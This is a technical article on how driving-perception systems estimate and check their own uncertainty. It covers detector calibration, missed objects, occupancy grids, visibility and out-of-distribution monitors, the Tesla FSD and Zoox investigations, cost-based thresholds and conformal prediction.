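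Cheap corrections after training worked much better. Isotonic regression, for instance, replaces each score with the success rate of similar scores on labelled data, under the constraint that a higher score never maps to a lower one. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted it on clean data, then tested it on clean data and on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption. The table gives calibration errors in per cent, averaged over the ten object classes:

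| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One isotonic fit for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| One isotonic fit per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| One per class, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Corruption more than doubled the error of the per-class fit, but the fit still roughly halved the camera detector's uncorrected error and cut the lidar detector's by two thirds. The adjustment in the last row lowers confidence when an object's internal representation looks unlike the training data. It helped only a little here and took as much as nine milliseconds longer on a data-centre chip. It helped more when the researchers fitted everything on drives in Boston and tested in Singapore, cutting the camera detector's error from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent.

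In ordinary 2D detection, calibration depends more on the type of detector than on the weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. DETR, a transformer-based detector, had an ECE of 0.44 on clear days and 0.58 at night. The small detector YOLOv8n had an ECE of 0.016 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so its scores seemed as trustworthy at night as by day, but the share of people it found fell from 45 to 25 per cent.

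### Right on average, wrong for a group

Suppose 1,000 pedestrian detections score about 0.8 and 800 of them are correct, so the scores are well calibrated on average. Of the 1,000 boxes, 900 are of adult height, and 738 of those (82 per cent) are correct. The other 100 are of child height, and only 62 are correct. The detector is slightly underconfident about adults and badly overconfident about children, and the two errors cancel in the average.

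Scores for rare objects have the same problem, because frequent classes dominate any correction fitted to all classes together. In the nuScenes test, fitting a separate correction for each class instead of a single one for all cut the camera detector's error from 7.5 to 3.0 per cent. Object size also matters. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting tiny people in infrared drone images, warns that pooling all detections distorts the measure of how much calibration degrades for the smallest figures. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) proposed corrections that depend on a box's position and size as well as its score.

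Weather can make confidence scores too high or too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each YOLOv8x detection is real. The model's calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on new images from the dataset used to fit it. On images of real fog from another dataset, 17 per cent of the detections it rated at about 9 per cent were real, so the model was underconfident and a system using it would discard real objects. In a separate test, a cut-off chosen to miss at most 20 per cent of objects on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night.

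Correcting confidence scores separately for each group requires enough labelled examples of each group. With 50 detections of children and a true success rate of 80 per cent, the measured rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. There would be far fewer than 50 examples of children at night in fog.

### A missed object has no score

Every number so far describes only boxes that the detector produced. If the street in the invented ECE example had contained another 200 pedestrians for whom the detector produced no box, the ECE would still be 0.105. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this as a drawback even of calibration measures designed for detection. Because missed objects don't affect calibration, YOLOv8n could stay well calibrated at night while it missed three out of four people.

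Detectors sometimes find an object but score it below the cut-off, so a lower cut-off would recover it. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), which describes a detector for spotting drones, reports that this happened in 68 per cent of the detector's 15,215 misses. Only 2 per cent of the misses had no overlapping box at all, which is about one in 400 of all the drones in the test. Road scenes in bad weather are much harder. When Taylor and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.001, which lets through almost anything, YOLOv8x still failed to find 11 to 18 per cent of the objects, and no threshold on detection scores can catch those.

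Other methods look for missed objects without relying on the boxes. Monitors such as *LFA* (2026) and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) learn to flag whole images in which a detector has probably missed something. Segmentation networks label every pixel, so the pixels showing a person lying on the road always have scores that can be checked, even if the network wrongly labels them "road" with high confidence.

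### Unknown space and uncertain positions

An occupancy grid distinguishes space that is probably empty from space the sensors have not observed. It divides the area around the machine into cells and estimates whether each one is occupied. When a lidar beam hits a van, the cells it passed through are probably free and the cell at the van is probably occupied. The beam provides no evidence about the cells behind the van.

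In a classic occupancy grid, every cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied. Suppose the odds that a cell is occupied are multiplied by 3/7 each time a beam passes through it. After three beams, the probability is down to 0.07. A cell that no beam has reached stays at 0.5, which means "unknown". Conflicting measurements can also leave a cell near 0.5, so it helps to store the number of measurements for each cell.

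An object list omits a pedestrian hidden behind the van, so the planner's input shows an empty road. But the grid marks that space as unknown, and the planner can choose a speed at which the car could stop before reaching it. Based on the stopping distances in the first section, the car can travel at 50 km/h if the nearest unknown cell in its path is 23 metres away, but only 30 km/h if it is 10 metres away.

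This protection depends on the grid having an "unknown" state. Many camera-based networks predict a label for every cell, including hidden ones. *SUG-Occ* (2026) defines the task so that each cell is either free space or a type of object, and *VoxSAOR* (2026) notes that most such methods make a single prediction without modelling its uncertainty. The missed object is then wrongly labelled as free space. *DSOcc* (2025) calculates that methods which force an early yes-or-no decision on each cell mark nearly 40 per cent of occupied cells as empty. *OCCUQ* (2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to each cell, and in one example the estimate was high around a construction site with rare road signs. This shows that the approach can work, but not how often it would catch a missed object.

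The score also leaves out uncertainty about the position, size and orientation of the objects a detector does find. A detector can be certain that something is a pedestrian and still place them a metre too far to the right. Some 3D detectors therefore predict a spread for each of these properties. Beemelmanns and colleagues checked these spreads by measuring how often the true value fell inside the stated range. For the position of objects that the camera detector had found, the actual frequency differed from the stated one by 4.4 percentage points on average. Correcting each class separately reduced the difference to 1.7 points on clean data and 3.8 on corrupted data. Ensembles were off by 29 points.

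Speed estimates are uncertain too. If the estimated speed of the pedestrian in the first section has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres per second, then after the 2.2 seconds the car takes to reach the spot, the pedestrian could be about 1.7 metres to either side of the predicted place. That is far enough to determine whether they are in front of the bumper or clear of the car. Beemelmanns and colleagues' detectors predict a speed for each object but not the uncertainty in that speed.

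## Detecting poor visibility, unfamiliar scenes and sensor faults

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it gives no confidence score for the miss, so any warning has to come from another source. Developers therefore add monitors, which check the perception system while it runs and flag likely failures. A monitor may check whether the sensors are producing usable data, whether the scene resembles the training data, or whether outputs from different sensors and different moments are consistent.

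### Checking whether the sensors can see

A blockage check searches the raw camera image for areas without detail. A common method divides the image into tiles and measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels within each tile. If a tile stays smooth for several seconds while the car is moving, something is probably stuck to the lens, because the view through a clean lens would have changed. The check outputs a status for each camera, such as clear, partly blocked or blocked. Similar checks count overexposed pixels to detect glare, or compare successive frames to detect a frozen camera. Real images always contain some random noise, so two identical frames in a row mean the camera has stopped delivering new ones.

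In fog, a car needs to know how far it can see. Each metre of fog removes the same proportion of an object's remaining contrast, so contrast falls as e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. Software can estimate β from the way lane markings fade with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast is left, which is about 3/β. If β is 0.06 per metre, visibility is 50 metres, but a pedestrian 31 metres away keeps only 16 per cent of their contrast. A detector that needs 20 per cent would not detect them until they were 27 metres away. A car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop on a dry road, which leaves a margin of four metres.

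These checks raise false alarms in plain scenes, since a white lorry that fills the view leaves as little detail in the image as a dirty lens does. They also miss problems in a small part of the image. A low sun may wash out only the patch that contains the car in front and leave the rest sharp.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from the training data. It usually works on the feature vector, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before it chooses a class. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, popularised a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance:

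D(x) = minₖ √[(f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)]

Here f(x) is the feature vector of image x, μₖ is the average feature vector of class k in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector computes the distance to the nearest class average and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass.

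Suppose a network has two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 4. One image lies 3 units from the pedestrian average on the first feature and 4 on the second. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation gives a distance of √(3² + 1²) = 3.2. Another image, 1 and 8 units away, is further off in plain units, but its distance is only √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 because the second feature varies more. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of pedestrian images lie within 2.4. With that threshold, the detector flags the first image and passes the second, provided that no other class is nearer.

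The usual benchmark score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared detectors on a network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. "Near" images show new categories that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images show very different things, such as surface textures:

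| Detector | Near (AUROC, %) | Far (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 55 | 74 |
| Largest softmax share | 76 | 85 |
| ASH, which prunes the network's features before scoring | 78 | 96 |

On near images, the Mahalanobis distance hardly beat guessing and did much worse than the network's ordinary confidence score. Near images probably matter more for a car, which is more likely to encounter an odd vehicle or an oddly dressed person than a close-up of tree bark.

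In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give one reason for such weak results. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, but those features may not separate familiar things from new ones. If "tall, thin and upright" was enough to recognise a pole in training, a stilt walker's features may be close to the average for poles.

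### Finding unknown objects on the road

An image can look familiar overall and still contain a strange object, such as a mattress in the lane. Anomaly segmentation therefore gives every pixel a score for how poorly it fits the known classes. *RbA* (Nayal et al., 2023) treats a pixel as unknown if it fits none of the known classes. The output is a map of suspicious regions, which a planner can treat as obstacles without identifying them.

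The *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark (2021) uses road scenes to test whether systems can detect objects missing from the usual training sets. On its anomaly track, the RbA method wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of ordinary pixels at the threshold that caught 95 per cent of the unknown ones. In a two-megapixel image, that would be about 90,000 pixels.

Shadows and wet patches are typical false alarms. Developers can remove many of them by ignoring small regions, but this can also remove distant objects, which appear small in the image. For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a box 20 centimetres tall is less than five pixels high at 80 metres. The method also fails if the network assigns the object to a known class with high confidence, for example by classifying a grey mattress as road.

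Lidar can measure the height of a mattress directly, but research on detecting unknown objects in lidar data is newer. Nekrasov and colleagues (2025) published *Spotting the Unexpected*, a road dataset for this task, and found the task difficult for the existing methods they adapted.

### Comparing sensors and moments

A sensor cross-check compares the difference between two sensors' measurements of the same part of a scene with their normal errors. Suppose a camera measures a pedestrian's distance as 31 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and radar measures it as 25 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.1 metres, so the six-metre gap is almost three times the normal error. The check then flags that object. If the gap shows up everywhere, the check flags the pair of sensors instead, because a knock may have moved one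 of them.

Cross-checks fail when both sensors are wrong at the same time. Suppose a camera misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and radar misses 5 per cent. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If half of the camera's misses happen where radar also fails, the rate rises to one in 100. Two networks that share a camera are even more likely to miss the same object. For example, all five detectors in the test by Vassilev and colleagues overlooked the same stop sign.

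Consistency checks compare the system's reports with physics and with its earlier reports. They use an object's track, and the computation is often simple. A pedestrian whose position jumps two metres in a tenth of a second would be moving at 72 km/h, so at least one of the positions is wrong or the tracker has confused two people. The output can include which rule was broken, which makes it easier to choose a response. In the Tempe crash, a rule against repeated changes of class would have flagged the woman's track seconds before the impact.

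Such a check can even catch a stilt walker mislabeled as a pole, because poles don't move, but it misses the error if the performer stands still. Strict rules also flag real events that look like errors. For example, a system that discards sudden appearances as glitches would ignore a child who steps out from behind a van.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Guérin and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that out-of-distribution detectors are built and tested to recognise unfamiliar inputs, while a safety monitor should recognise wrong outputs. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

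| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frames | 9,200 | 300 |
| Unfamiliar frames | 400 | 100 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would flag all 500 unfamiliar frames and no others. It would score perfectly on a benchmark for detecting unfamiliarity, but it would catch only a quarter of the errors, and four out of five of its flags would be on correct outputs. In a similar result from practice, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) compared many methods by the errors they caught and found that the plain softmax score did best overall.

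One argument for these detectors is that errors are much more common in unfamiliar conditions. In the example, the system is wrong on 20 per cent of unfamiliar frames and about 3 per cent of familiar ones. Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so an unfamiliar input is a reason for caution even if the output is right. And a monitor trained on known errors may not recognise a new kind.

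Recent evidence gives this defence some support. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested an adjustment for unfamiliar objects, which helped much more in a new city than on artificially corrupted data. Unfamiliarity seems most useful as one input to a decision, and developers should still judge the whole monitor by the errors it catches.

### What a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means

A threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar images flags the other 5 per cent. For a camera recording ten frames per second, or 36,000 an hour, that means 1,800 flags an hour, or one every two seconds.

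Suppose that in the same hour the camera is impaired for ten seconds, or 100 frames. Even if the monitor catches all 100, it also flags about 1,795 good frames, so only one flag in 19 is correct. Limiting false flags to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate below 0.003 per cent. Adding monitors makes this harder. If five monitors each have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and err independently, between them they flag 23 per cent of good frames, or about 8,100 an hour.

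Neighbouring frames are similar, so false flags tend to come in runs. The 1,800 flags might amount to 36 false alarms of five seconds each, which is still far too many if each one makes the car brake or sound a chime. Filtering flags over time removes many brief ones but adds a delay. The other remedy is to raise the threshold or make the alert quieter, but the monitor may then give no useful warning when the camera cannot see.

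### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether a monitor of this kind works in Tesla's cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded.

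*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative step. The analysis, numbered EA26002, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

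The alleged defect is in how Tesla's FSD detects impaired camera visibility and warns the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

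Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It told the agency that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage, it noted Tesla's public statement that "direct photon-counting", which uses the camera sensor's raw light readings, eliminates degradation from glare. Raw readings may well preserve detail that normal image processing loses in bright light, but they are less likely to help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

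On July 2, 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them concern the quantities that determine whether any monitor is useful:

- How long does the system take to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long after that does it alert the driver or disengage?
- Which conditions can it not recognise at all?
- What confidence threshold triggers each alert, and how many true and false alarms did the monitor produce in testing?
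- What did Tesla change to reduce false alarms and the braking they cause, and did the system miss more real cases as a result?

Delays in detection, alerting and driver reaction add up. At 110 km/h a car covers 31 metres per second. If the monitor takes one second to recognise glare, the alert takes half a second and the driver takes two seconds to react, the car travels 107 metres before the driver brakes.

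NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. In the letter, the agency quotes Tesla's public claims, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such claims have less reason to expect a failure, although Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

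Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on crash details, driver alerts, false alarms and the radar document. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked the agency to withhold marked parts of the company's data on eight reported incidents, so outsiders may see little of the evidence. An AI-generated article from 试驾备忘录, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), suggests that the investigation was still open on December 5, 2026.

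Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't yield a crash rate, because the number of miles that FSD drove in poor visibility is unknown. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The agency's findings are stronger evidence of how the monitor can fail than of how often it does.

### The Zoox smoke recall

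Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds driverless vehicles that carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas (Quartz, 2026) came upon a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. According to recall papers quoted in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out after a Zoox employee gave it remote guidance.

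No cones marked off the scene at that point. Firefighters later placed them across two of the three through-lanes, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox knew of no similar case.

In July Zoox recalled the software on all 105 vehicles in its fleet. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as a possible failure to "detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The software could already recognise some emergency scenes, and Zoox told Bloomberg that the update added the ability to detect smoke "in certain situations". Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026) reports that Zoox has installed the update on the whole fleet.

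More sensors evidently didn't remove the need for a visibility monitor. Smoke is also hard for object detection to handle because a car can't collide with it. A car that treats smoke as a wall will brake for every puff of steam, but ignoring smoke may lead it into a fire scene. Apart from the risk of a crash, the incident worried the authorities because driverless vehicles had been getting in the way of emergency crews. The top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of this a week before the recall, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

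### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (quoted in Electrek, 2025). His concern has some merit, because radar can mistake a metal sign above the road for a stopped car, and software that always acts on the more alarming reading will brake unnecessarily. But he was wrong to claim that sensor disagreement is why Waymo's cars can't use highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024, and the company later opened a freeway service, which it suspended in May 2026 because of trouble with construction zones.

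Cost is a better argument for cameras. Tesla is aiming for a total cost of $30,000 for its driverless Cybercab, according to the investment researchers Contrary Research, and it doesn't map each city in advance. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, also argues that a car should manage with cameras because people drive with their eyes, Crypto News Navigator reported. But people also slow down when the sun blinds them. A camera-only car can do the same only if it detects that it can't see, and the regulator doubts that Tesla's cars can detect this.

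Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), stresses that lidar and radar supply their own illumination, so they work in darkness and against a low sun. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, called them "an additional safety net" in an interview with Fortune (2025). But fog and smoke scatter lidar's light too, leaving the car with only the sparser radar data.

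When its sensors disagree, a car can trust its perception less and slow down until they agree or a closer look settles the matter. The software doesn't have to choose which sensor to believe, though Musk's question also assumes that it must. Disagreement is therefore useful information, and a car with only cameras gets much less of it, because the cameras' views overlap only in part and the same glare or fog can affect several of them at once.

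The evidence so far favours using several kinds of sensor in driverless cars. Waymo has the best crash record for such cars, but it also differs from Tesla in its maps, software and choice of roads, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from lidar and radar. Better cameras and larger models could narrow the gap. Until they do, a camera-only car depends more heavily on its visibility monitor, because it has no other kind of sensor to fall back on when the monitor fails.

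## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

A visibility monitor or an out-of-distribution detector produces a number, and developers must decide how high that number may go before the machine reacts. Many follow a convention, such as setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, which doesn't account for the harm caused when the monitor is wrong. They can instead use decision theory to derive the threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake.

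### Chow's rule

A reject option is a rule that lets a model decline to give an answer instead of guessing. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best such rule, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) restate in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, declining costs D, a right answer costs nothing, and the model's answer is wrong with probability p. Answering then costs pE on average, and declining always costs D. Declining is cheaper when

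pE > D, or p > D/E

If misreading a parcel costs €50 and asking a worker costs €1, a warehouse robot should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 2 per cent.

The rule works only if p, the estimated chance of error, is well calibrated. A robot that reports a 1 per cent chance of error when the real figure is 5 per cent will go ahead, at an average cost of €2.50 instead of €1. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between declining because an input is ambiguous and declining because it is new. Similar past cases can provide a reasonable p for an ambiguous input. A new input has none, so p is little more than a guess, and the system also needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs.

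Taylor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each box that a detector proposes. Let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box is real with probability p, keeping it adds an average of 1 − p false alarms. Dropping it adds an average of p missed objects, which are as bad as λp false alarms. The software should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, it keeps every box that has at least about a 9 per cent chance of being real.

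### Slowing down as a third action

A moving car can't simply decline, because carrying on is also a choice. It can slow down, though, which is cheaper than stopping. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 units, slowing costs 1 and removes 90 per cent of the danger, and stopping costs 20 and removes all of it. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the probability that carrying on leads to a collision, the average costs are 10,000p for proceeding, 1 + 1,000p for slowing and 20 for stopping:

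| Probability of collision (p) | Proceed | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | **0.1** | 1.01 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10 | **2** | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | **11** | 20 |
| 5% | 500 | 51 | **20** |

Slowing is better than proceeding when 9,000p > 1, or when p is above about 0.011 per cent. Stopping is better than slowing when 1,000p > 19, or when p is above 1.9 per cent. A car that could only proceed or stop would stop when p rose above 0.2 per cent. A car that can also slow down reacts at a probability 18 times lower than that, and stops only at one almost ten times higher.

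The probability p in this calculation is the chance of a collision if the car carries on, not the confidence score. If the pedestrian's score of 0.62 is well calibrated and the car would hit half of such pedestrians by carrying on, p is 31 per cent and the car should stop. If the same pedestrian were behind the long wall in the earlier example, p would be practically zero. On the same assumptions as the first case, a detection in the car's path with a score of 0.02 gives a p of 1 per cent, which is enough reason to slow down, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would have deleted it before the planner could respond.

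Stopping rarely removes all the danger. If a stop in a fast lane has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an equally bad crash, that adds 50 units to the cost of stopping, and the car should not stop until p reaches 6.9 per cent.

Probabilities near 0.01 per cent are hard to check. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 27,000 independent cases without a collision to show that the rate is below 0.011 per cent. Estimating such a rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 collisions, which would take some 860,000 cases, presumably simulated. A rate of 1.9 per cent can be estimated with the same precision from about 5,000 cases.

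Small errors near the threshold add little to the expected cost. If p is really 0.02 per cent, carrying on costs 2 units and slowing costs 1.2. Estimating 0.005 per cent when p is really 1 per cent is much worse, because carrying on then costs 100 units instead of 11. Needless slowing never wastes more than 1 unit, so a car with a doubtful estimate should lean towards slowing down.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

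No threshold helps much if a system's errors have the same confidence scores as its correct answers. A risk-coverage curve shows how well the scores separate the two. To draw it, researchers accept only the most confident share of the system's answers, called the coverage, and plot the error rate among them as that share changes.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. Ideal confidence scores would rank all 100 errors last, so the system could accept the other 900 answers without a mistake. A real model might still have 40 errors among its 900 top-ranked answers, or 4.4 per cent. If the scores carried no information, there would be about 90 errors.

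Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide the gap between the real and ideal curves into five parts:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, like the dozen pixels that fit both a pedestrian and a post.
- The model may be too simple to learn the best rule.
- Its scores may rank some wrong answers above right ones.
- A small test set adds chance variation.
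- Imperfect training and distribution shift add further errors.

Rabanser and Papernot regard only the ambiguity as irreducible, but a car can often reduce it by moving closer. In tests on small photographs sorted into 100 classes, they found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, because it hardly alters the order of the scores. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most.

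Temperature scaling can slightly change the order in which images rank by confidence. Suppose a three-class network gives image A the logits 1, 0 and −9, and image B the logits 1.3, 0 and 0. The largest softmax shares are 0.73 for A and 0.65 for B, so A ranks first. Multiplying all the logits by four changes the shares to 0.982 and 0.989, and B ranks first. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, therefore propose using the margin between raw logits. In the example, the gap between the top two logits is larger for B at any scale. They found margins more reliable than softmax scores across a range of tasks, including under moderate shift.

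Liang and colleagues also argue that one reject rule should cover errors on ordinary inputs, on known classes in new conditions (a pedestrian in fog) and on unknown classes. New conditions are a serious problem for any such rule. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted images more strongly, the models became confidently wrong, so declining the low-confidence cases removed fewer of the errors. The same happened on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

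### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a set of test cases into a guarantee about the next case. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) describe the common "split" version in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. Applied to the distance of pedestrians, with a target failure rate of 1 per cent, it works like this:

1. Take 999 pedestrians with known distances who played no part in training.
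2. Compute the error in the predicted distance for each.
3. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take number (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990 in that order. Suppose this error is 1.8 metres.
5. In use, widen every prediction by 1.8 metres. A pedestrian reported at 31 metres may be anywhere between 29.2 and 32.8, and the planner assumes 29.2.

The method relies on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 990th calibration error only if it ranks 991st or higher, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. This result holds for any network, though a poor network gets wider intervals.

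For n cases and a target failure rate α, the method ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 98 cases and a 1 per cent target, that is the 99th error, which does not exist. The only valid interval then covers every possible distance, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A target of 0.011 per cent requires at least 9,000 cases.

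For classification, the output is a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or post". The robot system KnowNo asks a person for help when its set contains more than one option.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 1 per cent is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With a single set of 999 cases, the long-run failure rate will usually be between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

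Like a calibration figure, it also averages over easy and hard scenes. If nine in ten encounters happen by day, with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the failure rate at night can be 5.5 per cent and the average will still be 1 per cent. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a compromise, with guarantees for groups that developers define in advance. Night encounters could be one such group if the calibration data include enough of them.

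Another problem is that 999 frames from 20 drives are not 999 cases exchangeable with a frame from a new drive. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), on robot navigation, avoids this by treating each whole environment as one case. For each calibration environment, it calculates how much the predicted boxes must grow to enclose all the objects from every position the robot might occupy. The resulting margin limits the misdetection rate in new environments whatever route the robot takes. With a safe planner, it also limits the collision rate. Both limits require the new environments to come from the same distribution as the calibration environments.

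Ries and colleagues tested conformal boxes on three driving datasets. They allowed each of a box's four coordinates to fail 10 per cent of the time. Up to 40 per cent of boxes could therefore fail on at least one coordinate, so the method guaranteed that at least 60 per cent of the widened boxes would contain the whole object. In the tests, 72 to 75 per cent did when every box got the same margin, and 69 to 72 per cent did when the margin depended on the detector's estimate of its own uncertainty. The boxes with varying margins fitted more tightly.

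Coverage was only slightly lower on CODA, a dataset the detector had not been trained on, which shows that the method works with a detector outside its training conditions. But the calibration cases also came from CODA, so the result doesn't show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

### Guarantees for missed objects

No method can widen a box that the detector never drew. Conformal risk control deals with missed objects by choosing the confidence cut-off itself, and Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended it to the successive steps of detection in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. If the detector misses an average share R of the objects in n calibration images, the rule picks the highest cut-off for which

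(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 covers the worst case for the new image, in which the detector misses everything. With 99 images and a budget of 20 per cent, R can be at most 19.2 per cent.

Taylor and colleagues tested this budget on real photographs of traffic in bad weather. A single cut-off for all weather missed 25 per cent of the objects in fog. Separate cut-offs for each kind of weather met the budget, missing about 19 per cent of objects in each, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. Separate cut-offs also met the budget at night, on another dataset, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

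At night the guarantee holds but is of little use, because a planner could hardly drive with a hundred phantom objects in every frame. The budget is also very lax, since it allows the detector to miss one object in five. And a car can only use a fog setting if it can detect fog, which the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not do reliably.

### Repairs for changed conditions

Changed conditions can also make a system too cautious. In a test reported in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), researchers calibrated predictions of vehicle movement on traffic slower than 5 metres per second, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. Coverage was 89.7 per cent on slow traffic and 99.8 per cent on faster traffic. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness, but faster traffic tends to follow straighter paths, which makes it easier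 to predict. Calibrating on faster traffic and testing on slow traffic would probably have left coverage below the target.

One repair is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, learn the weights from unlabelled data collected in those conditions. This suits a fleet, which can record many foggy images before anyone labels them. But weighting reduces the effective number of calibration cases. If only 100 of the 999 pedestrians were in fog and they received all the weight, the margin for a 1 per cent target would be the largest of those 100 errors. If none were in fog, the calibration set would have no suitable cases to weight.

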